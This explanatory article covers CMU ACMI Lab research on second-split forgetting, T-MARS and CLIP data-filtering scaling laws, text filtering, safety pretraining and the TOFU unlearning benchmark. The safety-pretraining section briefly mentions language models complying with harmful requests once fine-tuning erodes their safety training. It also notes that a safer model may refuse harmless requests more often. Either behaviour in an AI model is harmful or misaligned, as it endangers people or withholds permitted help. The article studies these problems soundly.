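# ACMI Lab research on data curation, memorization and unlearning

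## What is this research, and how can forgetting reveal mislabelled data?

The Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence Lab, or ACMI Lab, is a machine-learning group at Carnegie Mellon University directed by Zachary Lipton. His colleague Zico Kolter heads the university's Machine Learning Department and, according to Schmidt Sciences' profile *Zico Kolter*, chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board. Between 2022 and 2024, the two published five papers on how training data affects machine-learning models. The papers cover which examples to discard, how to tell that a model has memorized a text, and whether anyone can make it forget one. Pratyush Maini, a doctoral student who names both men as advisers, co-wrote all five.

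ACMI Lab and Locus Lab, Kolter's group, both deserve credit for the work. Locus Lab's site hosts the project page for one of the five papers, while the publication list on ACMI Lab's page *Zachary Lipton* includes none of them.

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022), presented at the NeurIPS conference, studied classifiers. *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at ICLR 2024, studied models that learn from image-caption pairs. Sachin Goyal shared first authorship, and Aditi Raghunathan joined the team. The same five people wrote *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (CVPR 2024), with Goyal as first author. Zhili Feng and Avi Schwarzschild worked on both papers about language models. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for unlearning, and the other, with Schwarzschild as first author, covered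 memorized text and appeared at NeurIPS 2024.

### Why hard examples are a problem

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "frog" or "truck" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Every training example has a label, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until that output matches the labels. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, and training may take dozens of epochs. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset.

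A large network has enough weights to fit every label in its training set, right or wrong. Part of that fit comes from general patterns, such as what trucks look like, and the rest comes from memorization, the storage of specific training examples in the weights. Memorization can be useful. Vitaly Feldman, whose work the 2022 paper builds on, argued that real data have a long tail of unusual cases, and that a model must memorize the few in its training set to handle similar ones later. For example, one standard image collection contains many buses seen from the front and very few from behind. Memorizing those rear views helps the model recognize others like them, but it only gets worse if it memorizes a frog labelled "truck".

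Someone cleaning a dataset would like to keep the bus and throw out the frog. The trouble is that a network learns both of them late. Earlier measures of difficulty mostly recorded how soon a model learns an example or how often its prediction flips during training, and they tend to give similar scores to examples that are hard for quite different reasons. Maini, Garg and colleagues distinguish three such reasons:

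- *Rare* examples come from a subpopulation with only a handful of members in the dataset.
- *Complex* examples come from a group that may be large but is difficult to classify, because it calls for a more complicated rule or for more data.
- *Mislabelled* examples carry a wrong label. In the experiments with artificial errors, the researchers drew the wrong label at random.

### How second-split forgetting works

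The method adds a second stage of training and observes which of the earlier answers survive it.

1. Divide the training set at random into two equal halves, A and B.
2. Train a new model on A until it reaches 100% accuracy there, which means that it reproduces the wrong labels too.
3. Continue training the same model on B alone until it fits B as well.
4. After every epoch of both stages, record the model's prediction for each example in A.

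Each example in A then receives two numbers. Write $y_i$ for the given label of example $i$ and $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ for the model's prediction after epoch $t$. The *first-split learning time* (FSLT) is the earliest epoch of training on A from which the prediction always matches the label:

$$\text{FSLT}_i = \min\{t^* : \hat{y}_{i}^{\,t} = y_i \ \text{ for all } t \ge t^*\} \quad \text{(training on A)}$$

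The *second-split forgetting time* (SSFT) is the earliest epoch of training on B from which the prediction never matches it again:

$$\text{SSFT}_i = \min\{t^* : \hat{y}_{i}^{\,t} \neq y_i \ \text{ for all } t \ge t^*\} \quad \text{(continuing on B)}$$

Misclassifying an example in a single epoch does not count as forgetting it, and some examples never reach an SSFT. A prediction counts as correct here if it matches the given label, so the correct prediction for the frog labelled "truck" is "truck".

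The model learns an ordinary truck, photographed from the usual angle, within a few epochs, and never forgets it because B is full of similar trucks. A cluttered photograph in a dataset that also holds simple handwritten digits takes longer to learn, but the model remembers it too, because B contains plenty of comparable photographs with correct labels. The bus photographed from behind is also slow to learn. B may contain no similar bus to reinforce or contradict what the model learned, so the model forgets it slowly. The model forgets the mislabelled frog's wrong label within a few epochs, because B contains many frogs labelled "frog" and each one trains the model away from "truck".

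### What the experiments found

The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Maini, Garg and colleagues gave a random wrong label to 10% of the examples in each half and trained ResNet-9, a small image network. During training on A, the model learned a large share of the wrong labels along with right ones. During training on B, it soon forgot the wrong labels but kept many of the right ones to the end.

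They measured the separation with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SSFT scored 0.94. The paper's introduction gives a range of 0.58 to 0.90 for measures from the first stage of training, but that range omits cumulative confidence, which scored 0.947. This competing measure adds up the probability that the model gives to the label over all epochs.

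| Dataset | FSLT | Cumulative accuracy | Cumulative confidence | Forgetting events | SSFT | FSLT and SSFT combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.580 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.377 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.300 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.386 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

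In the paper's results, SSFT outperforms the alternatives only on Imagenette, although the paper claims it does so on every dataset. On each of the other four, some measure from a single training run does slightly better. The combined ranking comes first on four datasets and ties on MNIST, which suggests that learning and forgetting times carry different information.

The weakest results in the table come from the older method that sounds most like SSFT. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva and colleagues (2018) counted "forgetting events" within one ordinary training run. A forgetting event occurs when the model gets an example wrong after getting it right. One of their aims was to detect noisy labels, but on three of the five datasets the count does worse than chance. Maini, Garg and colleagues suggest this is because a model often learns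 a wrong label so late that the run ends before it has had many chances to forget it.

Two further experiments tested complexity and rarity separately. For complexity, the researchers merged four classes of handwritten digits from MNIST with four classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, so that one label might cover both a digit and an animal, and corrupted 10% of the labels in each source. Many correctly labelled photographs took as long to learn as mislabelled ones, but SSFT separated the two groups clearly.

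To test rare examples, they used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. They cut the classes within each superclass to roughly 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images and trained the model to name the superclass. They repeated this over 20 random draws so that the difficulty of particular classes would not distort the result. Learning time tracked subgroup size closely, but SSFT hardly did, so SSFT does not find rare examples. The claim that models forget rare examples slowly but eventually comes from simulated data and theory. CIFAR-100 was also a mild test of that claim, because even a class of 32 images leaves about 16 in each half, so the model keeps training on rare cases in B.

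The team found genuine labelling errors in SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on one half of the data and then the other, and listed ten sentences from the first half that it had forgotten by the third epoch of training on the second. All ten had wrong labels. For example, "Lacks depth" was labelled positive, and "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" was labelled negative. This result comes from inspecting a short list, and it includes no estimate of how many errors the method missed.

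Early forgetting does not always point to a bad label. When the researchers trained a classifier to tell horses from airplanes, it quickly forgot airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, even though their labels were correct. The model had been relying on the background, and training on B, where most airplanes presumably have sky behind them, reinforced that shortcut. This is useful for a developer to know, but deleting those pictures would remove the examples that contradict the shortcut.

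### What happens when the forgotten examples go

Detection scores count all false alarms equally, but losing some clean examples hurts a model trained on the remaining data more than losing others. Maini, Garg and colleagues therefore removed growing numbers of CIFAR-10 examples, retrained, and measured test accuracy. With 10% wrong labels, removing the examples forgotten earliest (those with the lowest SSFT) improved accuracy, while removing the slowest to learn did little better than random removal. With clean labels, removing the slowest to learn was worse than random removal, which fits Feldman's argument that some late-learned examples are valuable. Removing the earliest forgotten from the clean data did less damage than random removal, so the correctly labelled examples that SSFT flags tend to matter less for accuracy.

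They also tried the method on artificial images. They generated 50,000 CIFAR-like pictures with each of two systems and had another classifier label them. Dropping the most quickly forgotten pictures raised accuracy on real test images by up to 10% for DCGAN and by less than 2% for DDPM, a diffusion model whose output resembles the real data more closely. The DCGAN gain makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because B consisted of real, clean CIFAR-10 images in this experiment. SSFT therefore had access to good data that a measure taken during training on A alone never uses.

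### Why wrong labels go first

The paper's theoretical part explains the order with a linear model and two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Inputs have $d$ coordinates. Each group of examples has its own $k$ signal coordinates, where its members have mean $\mu$, and Gaussian noise affects all $d$. Half A contains one mislabelled and one rare example, and B contains neither. Gradient descent on B changes the weights only by adding multiples of the examples in B:

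$$w_B(t) = w_A(T) + \sum_{j \in B} \beta_j\, y_j x_j, \qquad \beta_j \ge 0$$

Here $w_A(T)$ are the weights after $T$ epochs on A. The model still gives an old example its old label as long as the margin $y_i\, w_B(t)\cdot x_i$ is positive. For the mislabelled and the rare example, the margins work out as

$$a_{\text{mislabelled}} = \log T + c_m + \xi_m - k\mu^2 S, \qquad a_{\text{rare}} = \log T + c_r + \xi_r$$

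The term $\log T$ is the margin that training on A built up. The $c$ terms are small remainders, and the $\xi$ terms are mean-zero noise. $S$ is the sum of the coefficients $\beta_j$ of the examples in B that belong to the mislabelled example's true group. As training continues, $S$ grows and drives the mislabelled example's margin below zero. The rare example has no such term because its signal coordinates don't overlap with those of any group in B, so its margin only accumulates noise.

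From this the paper proves that, with high probability, there is a point in training on B when the model has flipped its prediction on the mislabelled example but still classifies the rare one correctly. If the signal occupies a fixed share of the coordinates, this probability rises with $d$. After unlimited training on B, the weights no longer depend on A and the model forgets both examples, so forgetting no longer separates them. The model then gives the mislabelled example its true class and guesses at random on the rare one. It still correctly classifies complex examples, which the theory represents as members of a large group with a weaker signal.

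### Where the method fails

The proof assumes that the mislabelled example belongs to a well-populated group, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. In a simulation in the paper's supplement, the researchers put the wrong labels in rare subgroups instead, and the model took about as long to forget them as it took to forget rare examples with correct labels. SSFT exposes an error only if B contains enough correctly labelled examples of the same kind to contradict it. It should therefore also miss consistent errors, because if annotators always mistake one species for another, B contains the same mistake. The AUC figures above come from random errors and do not cover that case.

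B must also resemble A. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, divided CIFAR-100 into two tasks with different classes and trained ten networks on one task and then the other. The networks forgot the slowly learned examples first. Across groups of test images, learning speed correlated at 0.995 with the share of networks that remembered the images. Under those conditions, forgetting time adds little to what learning time already shows, and networks forget complex examples early. Hacohen and Tuytelaars write that the pattern holds whatever the distribution of the new task. That is hard to reconcile with the result for merged digits and photographs, where the model learned many photographs late and still remembered them. The link seems weaker in language models, where *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) reports only a modest correlation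 between the order of learning and the order of forgetting.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, also has to be chosen carefully. If it is very low during training on B, a large network fits B without forgetting much of A, so almost all examples look alike. If it is very high, training may diverge and the network may forget everything. SSFT is fairly stable between those extremes. Its scores correlate at 0.81 between runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.52 for learning time. It also still separates wrong labels under Adam, a common training algorithm that makes learning time nearly useless for finding them.

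Whether SSFT remains competitive as an error detector is an open question. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many detectors but excluded SSFT because it included only methods that work from the record of a normal training run. No method won everywhere. The most reliable one averages the model's class probabilities over all epochs, then compares the average for the given label with the highest average among the other classes. It is closely related to cumulative confidence, which slightly outperformed SSFT on CIFAR-10 in 2022. It also scores the whole dataset in one run, whereas SSFT scores only half A and needs a second stage to do so. For someone who wants a list of probable labelling errors, the averaging method looks like the better first choice. The case for SSFT rests more on the removal experiments, where it avoided removing examples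 that the model needed.

The method's most demanding requirement is a model that has fitted all of A before the forgetting starts. Training on web data rarely produces one because, as Maini, Goyal and colleagues point out, it passes over each example only once or a few times. To test the method on image-caption pairs, they had to start from an already trained model, in an adaptation called C-SSFT.

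## Which training data should be discarded, and does the answer depend on compute?

Maini and colleagues built C-SSFT for models like CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns from web images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a second network does the same for a caption. Each training step adjusts the weights to move every image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. This contrastive training needs no human labels. The finished model can classify an image by embedding the names of the possible classes and choosing the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. Researchers call its accuracy on this task zero-shot accuracy, and they usually measure it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

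The CLIP score of an image $i$ and a caption $t$ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, where $f$ and $g$ are the two networks:

$$\text{CLIP score}(i,t) = \frac{f(i)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(i)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

A caption unrelated to its image should score low, so the score can also be used to filter data. LAION, a public collection of image-caption pairs, consists of pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, that scored above about 0.28. About 10% of the raw pairs passed.

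DataComp is a benchmark for comparing such filters. Every entrant gets the same pool of image-text pairs from the web and the same training recipe, and chooses only which pairs to keep. At the medium scale, the pool holds 128 million pairs, and the compute budget covers training on 128 million samples, counting repeats. If a filter keeps half the pool, the model trains on each remaining pair twice.

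### Filtering out images that only contain text

A high CLIP score may come entirely from words printed in the image. For example, a book cover matches a caption that gives the book's title, but a model can learn that match by reading the words, without learning what anything looks like. Maini and colleagues sorted 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand. In about 40% of them, the image contained text that matched the caption, and in 20.7%, that text was the only part of the image that matched.

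Their filter, T-MARS (Text-Masking and Re-Scoring), works as follows:

1. Run a text detector that finds the areas of writing in each image without reading them. This is about ten times cheaper than recognizing the words.
2. Paint over each area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. Use a trained CLIP model to score the masked image against the original caption.
4. Drop the half of the pairs with the lowest scores, and train on the original, unmasked images of the rest.

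On the 500 hand-sorted pairs, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 images in which only the text matched the caption. It also removed 76 of the 234 images that matched their captions and had no text to mask, because their scores were low anyway. Of the 96 images in which both the text and the visual content matched, it kept 46, while a simpler filter that deletes every image whose text overlaps with the caption kept 21.

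The researchers ran a controlled experiment to test whether those mixed images are worth keeping. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet images, added image-caption pairs of one type at a time, and measured accuracy on ten ImageNet classes.

| What the caption matches | Share of the 500 pairs | Change in accuracy per million pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, no text present | 46.7% | +0.23 |
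| Picture, with unrelated text | 9.8% | +0.24 |
| Picture and text | 19.1% | +0.27 |
| Text only | 20.7% | −0.89 |
| Nothing | 3.7% | −0.80 |

Images with useful visual content helped about equally, whether or not they contained text. Text-only images did as much damage as mismatched pairs, but this is probably exaggerated because the researchers made them by printing the caption over an unrelated picture. Apart from the text, each one was a mismatched pair, so a real book cover may do less harm.

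The new filters C-SSFT and C-RHO adapt older methods for finding bad labels. C-SSFT fine-tunes a trained CLIP model for five epochs on a separate caption dataset, averages each web pair's CLIP score over those epochs, and drops the pairs with the lowest averages. Because it averages scores, it resembles cumulative confidence more than the forgetting time it is named after. C-RHO compares the scores of two models, one trained for a single epoch on the web data and the other on a separate caption dataset. It keeps the pairs that the second model matches well and the first has not yet learned.

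The results on DataComp's medium scale were:

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128M | 17.6% |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 38M | 27.3% |
| Delete images with matching text | 34M | 29.4% |
| T-MARS | 25M | 33.0% |
| T-MARS and C-SSFT combined | 23M | 33.8% |

The combined method achieved the 6.5-point lead over CLIP filtering reported in the paper's abstract, while T-MARS alone leads by 5.7 points. For DataComp, the researchers used a fixed cut-off of 0.281 on the masked score instead of dropping half the pool, which kept only about a fifth of it.

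On LAION subsets of 2 to 64 million pairs, the advantage of T-MARS over no further filtering grew steadily as the researchers increased the pool size and compute budget together. They took this as a sign that filtering matters even more at large scale. But they always kept half of the pool and set the budget equal to the pool's size, so the model saw each remaining pair about twice at every scale. These experiments left open what happens when compute grows but the pool does not.

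### Why more compute favours a looser filter

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* kept DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs fixed and varied the number of samples seen in training from 32 million to 640 million. At 128 million, a model trained on the pairs that pass LAION's filter beat one trained on the unfiltered pool by 7.5 points, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered pool was better. By then the model trained on filtered data had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, while the other had seen each of its pairs three or four times.

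The paper's formula for this trade-off starts from a standard scaling law for data without repeats. If $y$ is the model's error and $n$ the number of samples seen, then

$$y = a\,n^{b} + d$$

Here $d$ is the error that no amount of training removes, $a$ sets the scale, and $b$ is a negative number that measures how useful the data are. Ignoring $d$, the slope is $dy/dn = b\,y/n$, so at any given point in training, the benefit of the next sample is proportional to the magnitude of $b$.

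The next step adds repetition. The researchers assumed that the usefulness of a sample halves after every $\tau$ repeats, so on pass $k+1$ it is

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

The half-life $\tau$ should be longer for more varied data. Multiplying the proportional fall in error over successive passes gives the error after $k$ passes, where $n_j$ is the number of samples seen by the end of pass $j$:

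$$y_k = a\,n_1^{\,b_1}\prod_{j=2}^{k}\left(\frac{n_j}{n_{j-1}}\right)^{b_j} + d$$

This example uses a good pool with $b = -0.18$ and a poorer one with $b = -0.10$, the values the researchers fitted to the best and worst of their four slices of data. The half-life of 4 is invented.

| Pass over the good pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $b$ | −0.180 | −0.151 | −0.127 | −0.107 | −0.090 |

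A sample from the good pool is less useful on its fifth pass than a fresh sample from the poorer pool. Training on the good pool alone is better when there is only enough compute for two passes over it, but with enough for ten, it makes sense to add some of the poorer data.

Working out how much to let in requires a rule for mixtures. Suppose a model alternates between two pools. One sample from each multiplies the error by about $(1+1/n)^{b_1+b_2}$, and two samples from a single pool with usefulness $b_{\text{eff}}$ would multiply it by about $(1+1/n)^{2b_{\text{eff}}}$. The two agree if $b_{\text{eff}}$ is the average of $b_1$ and $b_2$. For $p$ pools of equal size after $k$ repeats, the rule becomes

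$$b_{\text{eff}}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\hat\tau_i}, \qquad \hat\tau_i = p\,\tau_i$$

The half-lives grow with the number of pools because contrastive training compares each image with other pairs' captions. A pool $p$ times larger offers $p^2$ times as many comparisons, so the model needs $p$ times as many passes to get through them. In the example, if the poorer pool also has a half-life of 4, the mixture of the two pools starts with $b = -0.14$ and has a half-life of 8. Four passes over the good pool use as many samples as two passes over the mixture. After that many samples, $b$ is $-0.118$ for the mixture and $-0.090$ for the good pool alone.

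To fit the formula, the researchers ranked the pool by T-MARS score, split the top 40% into four equal slices, and trained a model on each slice for ten epochs. They then predicted the error for combinations of slices without training on any combination. For ImageNet, they predicted that the best choice would be the top 10% of the pool for budgets up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Consistent with these predictions, in actual training runs the top 10% did best on the 18 tasks at 32 million samples and the top 30% did best at 640 million. Filtering by plain CLIP score showed a similar reversal.

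The team also applied the formula to public CLIP models that other researchers had trained on up to 34 billion samples. An earlier scaling law had fitted these models badly when their datasets were small, but the new formula predicted their errors closely across two architectures and three pool sizes. This supports the way the formula handles repeated data at large scale. It is little evidence about where to set a filter, because the team did not compare different cut-offs on one pool.

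The paper's limits mostly concern whether its numbers apply in other settings. All the team's own training runs used a batch size of 4,096, and CLIP's performance depends heavily on batch size. The paper also assumes that half-lives grow in proportion to the number of pools, but pools that differ in variety may combine in a more complicated way. Nobody had shown that values fitted on 128 million pairs would hold for a pool a hundred times larger. The researchers suggest that in a larger pool, it might take more repeats of the filtered data before unfiltered data overtakes it. The cut-offs of 100 and 350 million are therefore best read as results for one pool.

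### Where image-caption filtering stands now

T-MARS no longer holds the best result on DataComp. *Filter like You Test*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, reports 40.1% on ImageNet at the medium scale, seven points above T-MARS alone. Its scoring model uses the training sets of the downstream tasks to learn which pairs are useful, and it can combine the scores of several existing filters. The method samples pairs according to their scores, with a penalty that stops the best ones from recurring too often. The comparison is uneven because T-MARS uses no data from those tasks. The penalty addresses the overuse of good data, a problem that the 2024 scaling laws also describe.

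Other papers study what makes a good filter. *Data Filtering Networks*, from ICLR 2024, showed that a model with high ImageNet accuracy can select worse training data than a less accurate model trained on a small amount of high-quality data. A trained filter also brings in knowledge from its own training data, which the compute budget does not count. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having a CLIP model select its own data. The model trains on the whole pool, scores every pair, and then continues on a mixture in which the top-scoring 30% or 40% appear twice as often. On DataComp's small pool, with eight times the usual budget, this beat training on the unfiltered pool and on a selection by OpenAI's CLIP. Training only on the selected pairs helped at first but did harm in longer runs,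 which agrees with the scaling laws. The researchers could download only 11.49 million of the pool's 12.8 million images because the other links had died, so DataComp results from different years are not strictly comparable.

In *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) call CLIP scores the predominant filter and propose replacing them with a small language model that can also process images. They used it to select training data for chatbot-style models that answer questions about images, and some of their test questions require reading text in the image. The premise of T-MARS is doubtful for such models because the examples it discards may teach a skill that users want. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) objects that T-MARS and most of its successors give each image-caption pair a single score, which hides whether every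 phrase in the caption fits the image.

AI agents have also begun to design filters. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code ten attempts at DataComp's small scale. It clearly beat the filter that keeps the top 30% by CLIP score, a baseline T-MARS had already beaten in 2023. In the main experiments, on fine-tuning data, agents without detailed guidance mostly adjusted one type of filter and seldom tried another.

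### Does the same hold for text?

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from filtered web pages. Three recent studies bear on whether the best filter for text also depends on compute, which they measure in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in training. This number grows with both model size and the amount of data.

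The clearest extension of the 2024 result is *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ranked web documents by similarity to benchmark questions and compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. The best share rose from 3% at $10^{20}$ FLOPs to 30% at $10^{23}$, roughly in proportion to the fourth root of compute. Repetition cannot explain this, because the models saw no document twice. The best share rose much more slowly when the researchers kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer, which suggests that larger models can learn from text that smaller ones cannot use.

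Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) did not find the same pattern in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They used a more common type of filter, a classifier trained to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web text, and also avoided repeats. Across several model sizes and training lengths, they saw no clear trend in the best cut-off once they allowed for noise. They suggest that the other team's result depends on extrapolation, which is a fair point about the 30% figure because that team's main set of models stops at $10^{22}$ FLOPs.

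The most radical answer is not to filter at all. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five standard filters to a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. The filters kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of many sizes on each version, repeating the data for as long as that helped. For models with at least 330 million weights, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower error than any of the filtered ones. For models with 15 million weights, it looked unlikely ever to beat four of the five. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

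Both explanations apply to this result. The filtered samples ran short and had to be repeated, as in the image-caption experiments, and only a large enough model could use the rest. The 2024 formula includes the number of samples but not model size, so its cut-offs cannot be applied to text. Mohri and colleagues also give a reason to keep filtering for now. They project that, on a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text from one standard filter at around $10^{30}$ FLOPs, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. This is a large extrapolation, since their own samples went up to only 10 billion tokens. They also expect plausible false statements to remain harmful at any scale.

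### Discarding unsafe text

Developers also filter text to stop a model from learning harmful material. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining*, using a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Their co-authors again include Lipton and Kolter, as well as Dylan Sam, Alex Robey, Yash Savani, Yiding Jiang and Andy Zou. The team rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and compared several ways of treating the harmful part. After pretraining, every model received ordinary safety training and then fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that each model complied with.

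| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0, plus milder harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The above, plus dialogues refusing the worst material | 25.1% |
| The above, plus educational texts on why such material is harmful | 20.0% |
| Full method, with harmful passages tagged | 8.4% |

Discarding everything harmful made the model less safe. The researchers attribute this to the model not learning how to respond to harmful material it has never seen. This is plausible, but the strict filter also removed a lot of ordinary knowledge, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The largest single improvement came with the tag, a special token inserted at random points in harmful passages. Because the model learns to predict the tag, a developer can also make the model avoid continuations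 in which the tag becomes likely. Adding the tag only during fine-tuning worked much less well, with an attack success rate of about 30%.

The safer model did about as well as the ordinary one on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The paper's introduction says the safer model refuses harmless requests modestly more often, but the results section reports no such increase. A later study, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), also adds synthetic texts during pretraining and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. Its approach does not obviously require filtering the rest of the data to make the model safer.

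Maini and colleagues intervened this early because they think harmful knowledge is difficult, perhaps impossible, to remove once a model has learned it. Their evidence includes their earlier work on unlearning.

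## How can one test whether a language model has unlearned something?

That earlier work started from privacy. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people ask an organisation to delete the data it holds about them. According to the European Data Protection Board, this right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten", is among the GDPR rights that people exercise most. Deleting a person's row from a database is easy, but a language model has no such row, because every training document shifts the weights a little and the effects of all the documents overlap.

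The sure way to remove the influence of documents on a language model is to retrain it without them, but no developer can afford that for every request. In an example in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), France's data protection authority, CNIL, says that a developer may in principle refuse when a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model, because retraining is so expensive. CNIL recommends filtering the model's output instead. It also warns that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if the chosen data had never been in its training set, and someone has to be able to check that it does.

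### Why TOFU invents its people

One can test unlearning by comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the data. This is nearly impossible for information about real people, because the same fact may appear on thousands of web pages, as facts about Harry Potter do, and the comparison model would need its own pretraining run.

Maini and colleagues avoided both problems in January 2024 with TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. The fine-tuning data is the only source of these facts. The retain model is another copy of the original model, fine-tuned with some of the invented authors left out, and training it takes little compute.

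In a trial batch, GPT-4 invented 50 authors from a simple prompt. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model might guess such details from its pretraining alone, so for the final version the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and gave GPT-4 title words from real books.

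TOFU has three forget sets, with 2, 10 and 20 authors. These are 1%, 5% and 10% of the data, or 40, 200 and 400 questions. The benchmark tests each model on four sets of questions:

- the *forget set*, about the authors to be unlearned;
- the *retain set*, about the remaining invented authors;
- *real authors*, a similar subject that was not in the fine-tuning data;
- *world facts*, which have little to do with authors.

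### How TOFU scores a model

Every model gets two scores, one for what it still knows and one for how well it has forgotten. *Model utility* covers the retain set, real authors and world facts. On each, the researchers measure the probability of the correct answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one (a measure called ROUGE), and how strongly the model prefers correct answers to wrong ones. Utility is the harmonic mean of the resulting nine scores:

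$$\text{model utility} = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}$$

A single very low score lowers a harmonic mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.30.

The score for forgetting starts from the *truth ratio*. For each question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_j$ in the same style. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. The truth ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by that of the paraphrase:

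$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(\hat a_j \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_j|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents correct for length, with $|a|$ as the number of tokens in answer $a$. Suppose the question is which genre an invented author writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong ones is romance. With invented numbers:

| State of the model | Right answer | Wrong answers, average | Truth ratio |
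|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| After unlearning | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| After too much unlearning | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.00 |

A retain model that was never trained on this author might also have a ratio of about 0.9. A ratio of 4 is no better, because avoiding the right answer so consistently shows that the model once learned it.

*Forget quality* compares the unlearned model with the retain model over the whole forget set. Each model yields one truth ratio per question, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap $D$ between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of ratios. This is the largest difference between the two models in the share of questions whose ratios fall below the same value. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as $D$ if both sets came from the same distribution. A high p-value means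 the test found little evidence of a difference between the models, and an unlearned model usually passes if the value is above 0.05.

Since a pass means finding no difference, a test with fewer questions is easier to pass. With $n$ and $m$ questions for the two models, the test detects a difference at the 5% level if

$$D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

For a model to fail the test, the gap has to exceed about 0.30 with 40 questions per model, but only about 0.10 with 400. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation for equal numbers of questions, $p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$. A gap of 0.2 therefore passes on the smallest forget set ($p \approx 0.4$) and fails on the largest ($p \approx 0.0000002$), so scores on forget sets of different sizes are not comparable.

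A model that never saw the data can also fail the forget-quality test. Maini and colleagues compared the retain models with the original Llama-2-7B, which had never seen TOFU. Its forget quality was 0.165 on the 1% set, 0.030 on the 5% set and 0.003 on the 10% set. The paper treats these results as confirming that the test works, but by the 0.05 standard the model fails on the two larger sets. This is probably because a retain model learns the style of TOFU's answers from the other authors in the dataset, which the original model never did. A low score on the larger sets is therefore weak evidence that any particular fact remains. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes the same difficulty in an experiment with images, where a sensitive test rejected models properly retrained without the data merely because the batch size or the number of steps was different.

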